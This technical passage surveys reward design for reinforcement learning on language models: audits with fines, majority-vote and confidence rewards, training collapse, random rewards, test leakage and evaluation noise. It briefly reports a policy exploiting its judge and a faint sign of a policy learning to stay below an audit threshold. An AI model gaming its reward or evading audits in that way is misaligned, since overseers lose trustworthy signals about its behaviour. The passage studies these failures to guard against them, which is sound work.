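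The judge needed the text of the reviews. When Ye and Benton trained it only on scores, with as much data as the largest version, the policy began to exploit the judge within 200 steps of every update. A judge that learned from the reviews without the scores did as well as one that had both. Ye and Benton also tried choosing the stories for the prompt's rubrics and example reviews by where the judge was most uncertain or disagreed most with the expert, but this worked no better than choosing at random.

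Ye and Benton ran only one or two seeds per method, and their expert was a model whose reviews cost little. A person who spent ten minutes on each story would need 500 hours for the first 3,000 reviews, so even the smallest version is expensive with human experts. The same approach could use a frontier judge for the reviews and an inexpensive one for the rollouts.

### Frequent audits

Trusted scores can also enter the reward directly, for a small share of rollouts. Wang and colleagues tested such audits with the Qwen policy and the Qwen reward model. An unaudited rollout keeps the small model's score. With probability p, the software audits a rollout and replaces the score with

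gold reward − F · max(0, excess − τ)

The excess is the small model's score minus the gold reward, τ is a tolerance, and F sets the size of the penalty. If the small model's score is 2.5, the gold reward is 0.5 and τ is 1, the excess is 2, which is 1 over the tolerance. The audited reward is then −4.5 with F = 5 and −49.5 with F = 50.

The main comparison kept the audit rate p times the fine F at 1, so rarer audits carried heavier fines. Two Gemma 4 judges then compared the trained policies with the SFT model.

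| Training | Rollouts audited | F | Win rate over SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| No audits | 0% | – | 66.6% |
| Rare audits, heavy fines | 2% | 50 | 67.2% |
| Frequent audits, light fines | 20% | 5 | 71.4% |
| Audits without fines | 5% | 0 | 68.0% |
| Targeted audits | 8.2% | 20 | 73.1% |
| Length penalty, no audits | 0% | – | 60.4% |
| Lower score of two reward models, no audits | 0% | – | 61.4% |

At the same expected fine, auditing ten times as often with lighter fines raised the win rate by 3.9 points (95% interval 1.6 to 6.5). Heavy fines give a few rollouts extremely negative advantages, as low as −28.7 compared with −7.5 for light fines, and these rollouts dominate the update.

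The targeted audits checked rollouts that the Qwen reward model scored much higher than the Llama one did. They produced the highest win rate, 2.3 points above random audits of 5% of rollouts with the same F, but the 95% interval for this lead includes zero. The threshold for targeted audits was also meant to select 5% of rollouts, but it selected more as the policy changed. Per thousand audits, both kinds raised the win rate by about the same amount. Random audits also have a predictable cost and no threshold that the policy could learn to stay below. Wang and colleagues saw a faint and statistically uncertain sign that the policy was learning to do this.

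Whether audits are worthwhile depends on the price of the trusted score. In a run of 600 steps with 512 rollouts each (307,200 in total), auditing 2% of the rollouts at the price of Claude Opus 4.6 on the medical tasks would cost about $820, and auditing 20% about $8,200. Gemma 4 26B could grade all of them for about $140. If an inexpensive judge is good enough, using it for every rollout makes more sense. Audits are more useful when the only trustworthy scores come from people or a frontier model, but the gold reward in this experiment came from two 8-billion-parameter reward models, and nobody has yet tested the method with human auditors.

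## Rewards from the model's own votes and confidence

Checkers, judges and reward models need reference answers, tests, written criteria or preference pairs. A project that has only questions can still compute a reward from the policy's own output, by counting how often its rollouts agree or measuring how confident it is in its tokens. Both rewards are calculated directly, without asking the model to judge its answers in words.

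### Majority vote

*TTRL* (test-time reinforcement learning; Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trained models on a test's questions without using the answers. The model writes several responses to a question, a program extracts the final answers, and the most common answer becomes the label. A response earns a reward of 1 if its answer matches the label and 0 otherwise, and GRPO then uses these rewards to update the model.

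Suppose the correct answer is 12. Of 16 rollouts, four answer 15, two answer 12, and the other ten give ten different wrong answers.

| Final answer | Rollouts | Reward from the vote | Advantage | Reward from the true label | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 (wrong) | 4 | 1 | +1.73 | 0 | −0.38 |
| 12 (correct) | 2 | 0 | −0.58 | 1 | +2.65 |
| Ten other wrong answers | 10 | 0 | −0.58 | 0 | −0.38 |

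The vote makes four wrong responses more probable and two correct ones less probable. It also treats the correct answer like the scattered guesses, and *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) criticises this loss of information. Still, ten of the 16 rewards are right, because the scattered wrong answers earn 0 even though the vote picked the wrong label. Zuo and colleagues call this a "lucky hit". When they began training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on AIME 2024, the vote found the correct answer to only 37% of the problems, but 92% of the rewards were right. The 92% figure is weak evidence for voting. The untrained model solved about 13% of these problems, so giving every response a reward of 0 would have been right about 87% of the time.

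More rollouts make the vote more consistent but not necessarily more accurate. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates votes that are wrong by chance from votes that are wrong because the model prefers a wrong answer. On a question with two possible answers, if the model is right 60% of the time, the vote is wrong in 21% of groups of 15 rollouts and about 5% of groups of 63. If the model is right only 40% of the time, the vote is wrong in 79% of groups of 15 and about 95% of groups of 63.

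The method needs no labels, but it needs several rollouts per prompt. Zuo and colleagues sampled 64 responses per question for the vote and trained on 32 of them, using eight A100 GPUs. Ten passes over the 500 problems of MATH-500 took 320,000 responses. GRPO already samples a group of responses for each prompt, so voting adds almost no compute if the same eight rollouts supply both the votes and the training data.

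Qwen2.5-Math-7B rose from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024, and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B rose from 32.7% to 73.0% on MATH-500. Part of the second gain probably came from learning to finish responses within the 3,072-token limit. Before training, the smaller model scored lower on the easiest MATH-500 problems (25.9%) than on the second-hardest group (32.5%), and its responses to the easiest ones averaged 2,339 tokens. After training on the easiest group, it scored 71.2% on those problems and averaged 624 tokens. Outside the Qwen family, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct rose from 43.9% to 61.6% on MATH-500.

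### Token entropy and self-certainty

Confidence rewards don't need a short final answer. Let π<sub>t</sub>(v) be the probability that the model gives token v of its vocabulary at position t. The entropy of these probabilities is high when the model is undecided:

H<sub>t</sub> = −Σ<sub>v</sub> π<sub>t</sub>(v) log π<sub>t</sub>(v)

The token-entropy reward is the negative average over the T tokens of the response:

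r = −(H<sub>1</sub> + … + H<sub>T</sub>)/T

Self-certainty instead measures how far the probabilities are from the uniform distribution U, which gives each of the V tokens in the vocabulary a probability of 1/V:

r = (1/T) Σ<sub>t</sub> KL(U ‖ π<sub>t</sub>) = (1/T) Σ<sub>t</sub> [−log V − (1/V) Σ<sub>v</sub> log π<sub>t</sub>(v)]

With a vocabulary of only four tokens, the two measures can rank the same predictions differently:

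| Probabilities of the four tokens | Entropy | Self-certainty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 1.39 | 0 |
| 0.85, 0.05, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.59 | 0.90 |
| 0.50, 0.48, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.79 | 1.27 |

The entropy reward favours the second row, where one token is clearly the most likely, while self-certainty favours the third, where two tokens are about equally likely and the rest are very improbable. Self-certainty weights every token in the vocabulary equally, so it depends mostly on the many improbable ones.

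### The sharpening argument

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), some of whom had worked on TTRL, compared five such rewards in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* They argue that all five sharpen the policy, meaning they concentrate its probability on outputs that were already likely.

For majority voting, the argument starts from the best policy under a KL penalty, which multiplies each response's probability by e<sup>r/β</sup> and rescales. The reward is 1 for the winning answer and 0 for the rest, so if the winning answer has a share p of the probability, its new share is

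p′ = p · e<sup>1/β</sup> / (p · e<sup>1/β</sup> + 1 − p)

With β = 1, an answer that starts with a 25% share, like the wrong answer 15 above, rises to 48%, 71%, 87% and 95% in four rounds. A correct answer with the same share would rise equally fast. A real update moves only part of the way, but He and colleagues prove that the share still approaches 100% if the winning answer stays the same and every update makes some progress. They checked this by training on four MATH-500 problems separately, with 1,024 rollouts per step. The winning answers went from 7–15% of the votes to 98.5–99.8% in 50 steps.

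The proof covers only majority voting. For most confidence rewards, He and colleagues sketch a similar argument, in which more probable responses get higher rewards and so become even more probable. Self-certainty doesn't fit this argument, because the model's next-token distribution can also be far from uniform at every position in an improbable response. The claim about all these rewards therefore rests partly on experiments.

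He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on 25 problems, one at a time, with a confidence reward. Training made the model's greedy answer correct on two problems where it had been wrong, and wrong on one where it had been correct. On the other 22, training raised the model's confidence in the answer it already gave.

But sharpening each problem separately cannot explain all of TTRL's gains, because it could at best raise accuracy to that of the initial votes. On one test, votes over 1,024 answers from Qwen2.5-Math-7B were right 50.8% of the time before TTRL, while single answers were right 68.1% of the time afterwards. For the 1.5-billion-parameter version, the figures were 37.3% and 48.9%. (He and colleagues call the test AIME 2024, but the trained scores are identical to those *TTRL* reports for AMC.) Training on some problems must have changed the answers to others. He and colleagues saw this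 directly when they trained on six problems whose highest-reward response was mostly wrong. Two other problems went from wrong to right each time, but they were unusually favourable cases because both had also improved in the earlier experiment.

### The rise and fall in accuracy

Over longer runs, accuracy rises and then falls. He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 mathematics problems with eight rollouts per problem. At first, majority-vote rewards worked as well as true labels on three competition tests, and sometimes better. Later, the share of rollouts that agreed with the vote kept growing while accuracy dropped.

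The rewards failed in different ways. With majority voting and self-certainty, performance declined slowly. The two entropy-based rewards led to repetitive text, because repeated tokens are easy to predict and lower the average entropy. Rewarding the probability of the whole response made responses very short, since every extra token multiplies that probability by a number below one.

Tuning mostly changed when training collapsed. With majority voting, runs with 32 rollouts per problem collapsed within 180 steps and runs with 16 within 220, while runs with eight or fewer lasted the whole pass through the data, as one would expect if more votes make a wrong label more consistent. A small KL penalty delayed collapse by only about 40 steps. The most stable combination of settings still collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or four passes. He and colleagues call collapse inevitable, but their data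 don't establish this, since more than 80% of the rewards stayed correct throughout the run with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, the starting model of Open-RS.

In runs of 600 steps with 32 problems per step, training on 32 or 128 different problems stayed stable, while training on 512 or more collapsed. The results for 32 and 512 problems were the same across three random seeds. He and colleagues then chose 32 problems on which the untrained model's most common answer was wrong and had more than 40% of the votes. After 100 steps, the majority answers to these problems were always wrong, yet accuracy on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023 still improved. Training on the 40 AMC problems themselves, without answers, also raised accuracy on both tests without collapse. A project with a few dozen unlabelled questions from its own field can therefore try majority voting at fairly low risk.

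He and colleagues also use collapse to predict how much a model will gain from ordinary reinforcement learning with true labels. Their measure, the Model Collapse Step, is the training step at which fewer than 1% of the rewards from voting are still correct. For seven models from the OLMo, Llama and Qwen families, it ranged from 14 to 195 under settings chosen to speed up collapse. Models that collapsed later gained more, and the step predicted these gains better than the gap between pass@256 and pass@1 did. Testing all seven models took an estimated 1.19 billion tokens, compared with 6.66 billion for the full training runs.

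The training needs no labels, but the measure does, although the paper describes it as label-free. Deciding whether a reward is right requires the correct answer, so a project would need at least a small labelled sample. The pattern also comes from only seven models, and differences between model families may explain part of it. The measure is best used to choose between candidate base models, where even a rough ranking can save several full runs.

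### Comparing the gradients of votes and true labels

Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) argue in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* that looking at one problem at a time is misleading, because all problems in a batch change the same weights. They measure the cosine between the gradient that majority voting produces and the one that true labels would produce from the same responses. The cosine is 1 if the two gradients point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposed.

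Even two updates from true labels differ if they use different problems, since much of each gradient is specific to its problem. To correct for this noise, Wilson and colleagues split the problems at random into halves A and B and calculate three cosines:

- X, between the vote update on A and the true-label update on B
- Y, between the true-label updates on A and B
- Z, between the vote updates on A and B

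The noise-corrected cosine is

c = X/√(YZ)

For Qwen3-1.7B-Base, X was 0.834, Y was 0.842 and Z was 0.831, which gives c = 0.834/0.836 = 1.00. The vote update agreed with true labels about as well as true labels agreed with themselves. Across all five Qwen and Llama models, which had 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, c was between 0.99 and 1.02, and each 95% interval included 1. The widest interval was 0.92 to 1.07, for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct.

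These figures leave out groups whose responses are all right or all wrong, because true labels give them no gradient. Voting still rewards the most common wrong answer in an all-wrong group. When Wilson and colleagues put such groups back for Qwen3-4B-Base, c was 0.985, still consistent with 1. But the part of the vote update that pointed away from the true-label update grew from 43% to 75% of the true-label update's size. On a hard dataset, voting therefore adds a lot of noise even if the average direction is right.

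### Why wrong votes cancel

Vectors that share a direction add up much faster than vectors that don't. If B gradients all have some component in common, the length of their sum eventually grows in proportion to B. If they point in unrelated directions, it grows only with √B. Let ρ be the average cosine between the true-label gradients of two problems, ρ<sub>e</sub> the average cosine between the errors from two wrong votes, and ε the share of problems with a wrong vote. If errors and gradients are equally large for each problem, the error in the whole update, relative to the true-label update, has the size

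√(ε · [1 + (εB − 1)ρ<sub>e</sub>] / [1 + (B − 1)ρ])

Wilson and colleagues measured a ρ of 0.022 on problems where Qwen3-4B-Base's vote was right. With that value and 30% wrong votes, the formula gives:

| Problems per batch | Errors with no shared direction (ρ<sub>e</sub> = 0) | Errors as aligned as the gradients (ρ<sub>e</sub> = 0.022) |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.47 | 0.49 |
| 256 | 0.21 | 0.35 |
| 4,096 | 0.06 | 0.30 |

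Unrelated errors shrink as the batch grows, but aligned errors never fall below 0.30. The measured vote errors had an average cosine of 0.0002 to 0.0004, about the same as for a random reward. The shared part of the true-label gradient began to dominate at 37 to 66 problems per batch, depending on the model.

A wrong vote on a problem also has little influence on the model's response to it. In a batch of 64, a problem's own gradient caused less than 1% of the change in that response. In the first training batch of Qwen3-4B-Base, 76 problems had a wrong vote, but Wilson and colleagues estimate that the whole update raised expected accuracy on 82% of them.

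Wilson and colleagues tested whether the direction of errors matters more than their number by corrupting the true labels for the same Qwen3-1.7B-Base responses in two ways. Flipping 30% of the rewards at random left c at about 1, as expected for checker errors with a positive J. Flipping about the same share by a common rule, which targeted the longest correct and the shortest wrong responses, lowered c to −0.13, so the update pointed slightly away from the true-label direction. At 20%, c was 1.01 with random flips and 0.29 with the common rule.

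Confidence rewards fall between these extremes because they favour the same kind of response on every problem. On this model, c was 0.90 for self-certainty, or 0.97 after correcting for response length. On the two Llama models, the corrected values were only 0.76 and 0.79. Voting is the better choice where a program can extract and compare answers.

### Why true labels still ended ahead

Wilson and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base with each reward on identical problems, using 256 problems per step and 16 rollouts per problem. After 20 steps, the voting reward had raised the accuracy of single answers on MATH-500 by 23.7 points, about 90% of the 26.2-point gain from true labels. The accuracy of the majority answer among 64 samples rose from 74.7% to 77.2% with the voting reward, only about a quarter of the gain from true labels, which raised it to 84.5%.

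This supports part of the sharpening argument, since the model mainly learned from voting to give its usual answer more often. But it also corrected some wrong majorities. Of 66 hard test problems with a wrong majority at the start, 13 (20%) had a correct majority after training, compared with 7% from resampling alone.

The cause of the remaining gap is unknown. Doubling the batch to 512 problems did not close it, so errors that a larger batch would cancel are not the main explanation. Errors from different training steps pointed in slightly similar directions, with an average cosine of 0.03 compared with 0.40 for true-label gradients, and they built up a little faster than unrelated errors would. The all-wrong groups may also contribute, because the model keeps training on them under voting but not under true labels. The size of the gap is also uncertain, since there were only two runs per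 reward and one trained model, but a project that has correct answers still has good reason to use them.

### Where the two accounts disagree

The two accounts predict different results for small batches. If wrong votes must cancel, training on votes should fall further behind training on true labels when a step contains fewer than about 50 problems. In batches of eight, a problem's own gradient already caused 3% to 30% of the change in its responses. If each problem simply moves towards its own majority answer, the other problems in the batch should matter little. The runs on single problems fit both accounts, because a batch of one has no other problems to cancel an error. He et al. also saw collapse within 20 steps when they updated on one problem at a time, but they attribute it to rewards that went out of date as the policy changed.

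In the experiments on dataset size, a run that repeated each of 32 problems 600 times stayed stable, while one that repeated each of 512 problems about 38 times collapsed. This is the opposite of what Wilson et al. expect, which is that voting fails when the same prompts return until the model's errors accumulate. He et al. suggest that a small dataset changes the model only locally, and they found that the policy moved about half as far from its starting point with 32 problems as with 512. A simpler explanation is that under GRPO, a problem stops changing the model once all eight rollouts agree, whether the answer is right or wrong. A small dataset reaches that point quickly, while a large one keeps supplying groups of rollouts that disagree. Logging the share of unanimous groups would test this explanation.

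Under both accounts, shared misconceptions, such as a wrong rule that the model applies to many problems, should cause trouble. The sharpening argument implies that unrelated mistakes should become just as entrenched on their own problems, whereas Wilson and colleagues argue that these cancel out and only the shared rule remains. Neither team tested this with natural mistakes. A direct test would be to train separately on two sets of problems with equally many wrong votes, one where the model makes the same mistake throughout and one where its mistakes are unrelated, and compare accuracy on new problems.

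The accounts may also describe different stages of training. Wilson and colleagues' runs lasted 26 steps, while the stable settings in the other study took hundreds of steps to collapse. A policy that gave the same answer to every problem would always match its own majority vote and so earn full reward, and its errors would all be in the same direction. If training drifts towards such shortcuts, wrong votes that cancel out early could stop doing so later.

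### Withholding the label when agreement is weak

GRPO makes weak majorities more dangerous, because rollouts that match the vote get larger advantages when there are fewer of them. SCRL, the method in *What If Consensus Lies?* (Yan, Liang and colleagues, 2026), therefore labels the top answer positive only if it has at least 37.5% of the votes and leads the next one by more than 12.5 percentage points. It also penalises answers that have less than 12.5% of the votes and come from responses with at least average entropy.

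In the group of 16, the wrong answer, 15, has 25% of the votes, too few for a positive label. The correct answer has 12.5%, just enough to avoid a penalty. Each of the ten other answers has 6.25% and is penalised if the model was uncertain when writing it. If all ten are penalised, the correct answer and 15 both get an advantage of +1.29, ignoring a small entropy term. The update no longer suppresses the correct answer, but it doesn't favour it over 15.

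Yan and colleagues compared SCRL with TTRL on five tests, sampling 32 responses per question and training on 16.

| Model and method | AIME 2025 | AMC | MATH-500 | Minerva | GPQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, TTRL | 2.6% | 39.4% | 66.9% | 31.6% | 25.0% | 33.1% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, SCRL | 8.4% | 41.5% | 68.2% | 29.5% | 25.7% | 34.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, TTRL | 16.8% | 65.7% | 85.7% | 14.5% | 25.5% | 41.6% |
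| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, SCRL | 26.9% | 66.9% | 85.6% | 41.6% | 25.4% | 49.3% |

Most of the larger model's 7.7-point gain comes from Minerva, a set of science problems on which TTRL became unstable. Without Minerva, the gain is 2.8 points, nearly all of it from AIME 2025. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, which by Wilson and colleagues' estimate is too few for wrong votes to cancel out. It is also the hardest of the mathematics tests, so its votes are often weak. On MATH-500, withholding labels made little difference.

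The penalties mattered more than the thresholds. Removing the thresholds lowered the 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy on AIME 2025 from 8.4% to 3.9%, while removing the penalties lowered it to 1.2%, below the untrained model's 1.9%. On AMC, removing the thresholds raised accuracy very slightly.

The smaller model's loss on Minerva shows a risk of strict thresholds. Correct answers there can differ in rounding or form, which splits their votes and leaves too few positive labels. A program that recognises equivalent answers before counting votes would help. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also uses a tool to check answers, which can overturn a popular but wrong one. This adds evidence from outside the model, but only for tasks where a tool can check the answers.

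## Random rewards, leaked test problems and noisy scores

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) tested rewards that, unlike those from votes and confidence, don't depend on what the model wrote. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and set each response's reward to 1 or 0 by a coin toss. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points. A coin toss accepts half of all answers, whether correct or wrong, so J is 0 in the formula for checker errors and the model should learn nothing.

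### Five rewards and ten models

All the runs used the DeepScaleR problems, with 16 rollouts per problem and no KL penalty. Each run took about 24 hours on eight A100 GPUs. The untrained model scored 49.4%.

| Reward | What earns a 1 | MATH-500 after 300 steps | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| True labels | The correct answer | 78.5% | +29.1 |
| Majority vote | The untrained model's most common answer among 64 | 76.5% | +27.1 |
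| Wrong labels | The most common answer, on problems where it is wrong | 73.5% | +24.1 |
| Random | A coin toss | 70.8% | +21.4 |
| Format | Any answer in the required box | 63.2% | +13.8 |

Accuracy eventually rose by a similar amount when the chance of a reward was 0.1% instead of 50%, even though only about one group of rollouts per step contained any reward.

Other models benefited less. Random rewards helped Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B only after 100 steps, and Llama and OLMo 2 models improved little or got worse. Shao and colleagues also ran TTRL, the majority-vote method, on all ten of their models. It worked on the Qwen models but on few of the others, although TTRL's developers had reported a large gain for one Llama model.

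One cause of the difference seems to be that Qwen2.5-Math-7B often writes Python code and then makes up the output, because it can't run the code. Before training, it did this in 65% of its responses, and 60.9% of those were correct, compared with 28.0% of the rest. Training with random rewards raised the share of responses with code to 95.6%. If accuracy with and without code had stayed the same, this increase alone would have raised the score to about 59.5%, so it accounts for roughly half of the gain.

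Encouraging a habit like this helps only if it usually leads to correct answers. Forcing responses to begin with "Let's solve this using Python", without any training, raised the 7-billion-parameter model's score to 64.4% but lowered that of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 36.8% to 15.2%. Training that rewarded only responses containing the word "python" improved the Qwen2.5-Math models but helped the other models little.

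### How clipping could turn noise into a signal

Random rewards don't depend on the response, so every response has an average advantage of zero. Without clipping, the upward and downward pushes on each token cancel on average. Clipping removes some of these pushes, depending on ρ, the token's current probability divided by its probability when the model wrote the response. With limits of 0.8 and 1.2, the effects are:

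| ρ | Positive advantage | Negative advantage | Average effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.8 | Raises the probability | None (clipped) | Up |
| 0.8 to 1.2 | Raises the probability | Lowers the probability | None |
| Above 1.2 | None (clipped) | Lowers the probability | Down |

Clipping therefore pulls a token's probability back towards its old value. For a token that started at 0.02, the downward pull begins when the probability rises to 0.024, and the upward pull begins when it falls to 0.016. For a token that started at 0.85, the upward pull begins at 0.68, but the downward pull would begin at 1.02, and a probability can't exceed 1. Clipping can thus only pull likely tokens up, so according to Shao and colleagues the model gradually does more of what it already tended to do.

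Clipping can only have an effect when training makes several updates per batch of rollouts, because ρ is 1 at the first update. Shao and colleagues normally made eight updates per batch. When they made only one, accuracy did not improve reliably, but those runs also had an eighth as many updates in total. When they instead removed clipping from the loss, results varied widely between seeds, and some runs still reached high accuracy.

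Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, dispute the explanation. In their runs on the same model, clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and accuracy often improved without clipping and sometimes fell with it. They also calculate that the unclipped part of the objective is at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. This calculation is less convincing than the runs, because random updates tend to cancel out while a bias accumulates. At a ratio of 17, a constant bias would match their combined effect after about 17<sup>2</sup> = 289 updates, and a run of 300 steps with eight updates each has 2,400.

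Chen and colleagues propose that random rewards harm strong models less. If n of G rollouts are correct, the correct ones lose on average a total advantage (before division by the standard deviation) of

n(G − n)/G

In a group of 16 rollouts, the loss is 4 when eight are correct and 1.75 when either 14 or two are correct, so the formula favours very weak models as much as strong ones. It measures how much useful signal is missing, but does not explain why accuracy would rise.

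Their experiments are better evidence that the effect isn't limited to Qwen2.5-Math. A Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 improved from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 within 100 steps of training on random rewards without clipping, but its gradients exploded at around step 150. With clipping, it also improved, and its gradients didn't explode. This model writes long solutions, so part of the gain may come from finishing more of them within the 8,192-token limit.

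### Testing whether the model had seen the problems

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, suspected that the models had seen the MATH-500 test problems during pretraining. They gave each model the first 60% of each problem and counted how often it completed the rest word for word.

| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 21.2% | 3.8% |
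| AMC | 42.2% | 33.7% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 13.3% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 version | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B also correctly answered 53.6% of the truncated MATH-500 problems. The sharp drop on tests published after the Qwen2.5 models is strong evidence of leakage. In Shao and colleagues' experiments, the rewards other than true labels also had much less effect on AIME 2025 accuracy, changing it by −0.4 to +4.5 points.

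For a test that could not have leaked, Wu, Zhang and colleagues generated random arithmetic expressions. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 of them and tested it on 300 others. The answers have many decimals, so exact matches are rare, and the correct reward gave partial credit for an answer a when the true value was b:

r = 1 − ½ min(|a − b|, 1) − ½ min(|a − b|/|b|, 1)

(The original adds a tiny constant to |b| to avoid division by zero.) If the true value is 6,490 and the model answers 6,500, it loses the full half point for absolute error but almost nothing for relative error, and earns about 0.5.

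Correct rewards steadily improved the model. Random rewards produced at most small, unstable gains on expressions with five operations, and these gains gradually disappeared with ten. Inverted rewards quickly ruined performance.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues conclude that leaked problems, not mathematical skill, explain the gains on MATH-500. The experiment doesn't fully separate the two, because the new problems are both unfamiliar to the model and hard for it. Leakage is also compatible with the clipping explanation, since Wu, Zhang and colleagues suggest that a memorised solution consists of likely tokens, which clipping favours.

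### Skill on problems that had not leaked

The comparison still needs a test that has not leaked but that the model can already do. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Mirage or Method?*, used Operation, a set of questions that define new mathematical operations. Neither Qwen2.5-7B nor Llama-3.1-8B could complete any truncated question, but both solved many of the full questions when allowed several attempts (pass@k). Wu, Wang and colleagues consider both models weak on BBH, a set of reasoning tasks also included in the table. They trained the models on mathematics problems for MATH-500 and on logic puzzles for the other two tests.

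| Model and test | Before | Random rewards | Correct rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH-500 (leaked) | 40.8% | 57.5% | 71.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Operation | 27.2% | 53.6% | 82.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, BBH | 45.2% | 32.7% | 62.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, MATH-500 | 32.5% | 26.8% | 38.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Operation | 60.4% | 69.2% | 76.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, BBH | 38.6% | 32.1% | 49.1% |

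Random rewards improved both models on Operation, so leakage is not necessary for the effect. The results are less clear on whether skill is the deciding factor. Before training, Qwen answered more questions correctly on BBH than on Operation, yet random rewards harmed it on BBH. Some of its initial BBH accuracy may come from guessing, because many BBH questions are multiple choice. Correct rewards gave the best result in every row and helped even where random rewards did harm.

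### What the 2026 experiments add

Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) found in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* that the effect of random rewards also depends on the training prompts. Random rewards could improve a model trained only on mathematics prompts if it already favoured the correct answers, but they made models worse when the prompts covered many subjects. The mathematics sets had 100 prompts and the mixed-subject sets had 10,000, so the number of prompts may explain part of the difference.

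Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran the most informative replication, *Probe with Participation Trophies*. They took two checkpoints of OLMo 2 7B, one from the end of its main pretraining and one after a further 5 billion tokens of more carefully selected text. They had each checkpoint generate a set of responses to synthetic GSM8K-style problems, then trained both checkpoints on each set, with identical random rewards and 16 runs per combination.

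| Responses from | Model in training | Before | Best run | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier checkpoint | Earlier checkpoint | 2.5% | 9.5% | +0.6 |
| Earlier checkpoint | Later checkpoint | 13.5% | 80.0% | +4.5 |
| Later checkpoint | Earlier checkpoint | 2.5% | 14.0% | +2.9 |
| Later checkpoint | Later checkpoint | 13.5% | 57.0% | +13.7 |

The problems were synthetic, so the models cannot have memorised them. The later checkpoint gained more even from identical responses and rewards, so something about the starting model also matters, and Chen and colleagues' account, which relies on the accuracy of the responses, cannot fully explain the gains.

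The averages are more useful than the best runs. The run that reached 80.0% gained 66.5 points, which accounts for about 4.2 points of the 4.5-point average gain. The other 15 runs gained about 0.4 points on average. Chance alone can therefore make a single run with random rewards look like a breakthrough or a failure. When the later checkpoint trained on its own responses, the gain did not depend on one lucky run.

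In their October 2026 survey, Gupta and Joshi consider the cause of gains from random rewards unresolved. The evidence rules out the simplest version of each explanation. Random rewards can help on problems that have not leaked and without clipping, and equally accurate responses don't lead to equal gains. Leakage probably inflates the gains on MATH-500, and clipping may strengthen existing habits in some runs. The February 2026 revision of *Spurious Rewards* still favours clipping as the explanation, but Shao and colleagues now state that gains from random rewards "do not reflect genuine capability improvements".

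### How much a small test can show

If a model answers n problems once each and gets a share p right, the standard error of its score is

√(p(1 − p)/n)

Open-RS scored 46.7% on the 30 problems of AIME 2024. The standard error is √(0.467 × 0.533/30) = 0.091, or about 9 points, so a 95% interval runs from roughly 29% to 65%. On MATH-500, a score of 80% has a standard error of 1.8 points.

Sampling more answers per problem removes only part of this error. Suppose a model solves half of the 30 problems 80% of the time and the other half 10% of the time. The variance has one part from the choice of problems (0.1225) and one from the random answers (0.125):

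standard error = √((0.1225 + 0.125/k)/30)

With one answer per problem (k = 1), the score's standard error is 9.1 points. With 32 answers per problem it is still 6.5, because 30 problems are a small sample of those the competition could have included. When two checkpoints are compared on the same 30 problems, only the noise from sampling answers matters, and 32 answers per problem reduce it from 6.5 points to 1.1.

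Choosing the best of several scores biases the result upward. If ten checkpoints were equally good and each answered the 30 problems once, the highest score would overstate their accuracy by about 10 points on average (1.54 times the 6.5-point error).

Verma reports that the ranking from a 36-sample evaluation changed when the evaluation was expanded to 500 samples. This should happen often. If one model answers 30% of questions correctly and another 25%, and their errors are independent, the weaker model will score higher on a 36-question test about a third of the time. With 500 questions, the chance falls to about 4%.

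### The choice of baseline

The measured gain from training also depends on how the untrained model's answers are generated. PocketRL's 79.9% on MATH-500 is about 30 points above the untrained model's score with greedy decoding (50.0%), but about 50 points above its score with random sampling (30.2%). Random sampling lowers an untrained model's score more than a trained model's because the untrained model gives unsuitable tokens too much probability. If each token had a 0.1% chance of ruining a solution, only 37% of 1,000-token solutions would avoid such an error. Training that makes the model more deterministic removes many of these errors, but greedy decoding also does this without any training.

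Prompts have similarly large effects. An irrelevant prompt raised the untrained model's MATH-500 score by 19.4 points over Qwen's default prompt, according to *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up post by the team that ran the random-reward experiments.

Chandak, Goel and Prabhu checked the baselines in seven widely shared papers on reinforcement learning, including *Spurious Rewards*. They compared the reported scores of the untrained models with Qwen's official figures and with a standardised re-evaluation called Sober Reasoning. Most of the papers reported baselines that were much too low, and in quite a few cases the trained model scored below the correctly measured starting model. They suggest that better prompts, answer extraction, sampling temperatures and length limits could produce much of the improvement without training. Qwen's official tests included worked examples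 in the prompt, so the comparison is somewhat strict, but adding examples requires almost no extra resources.

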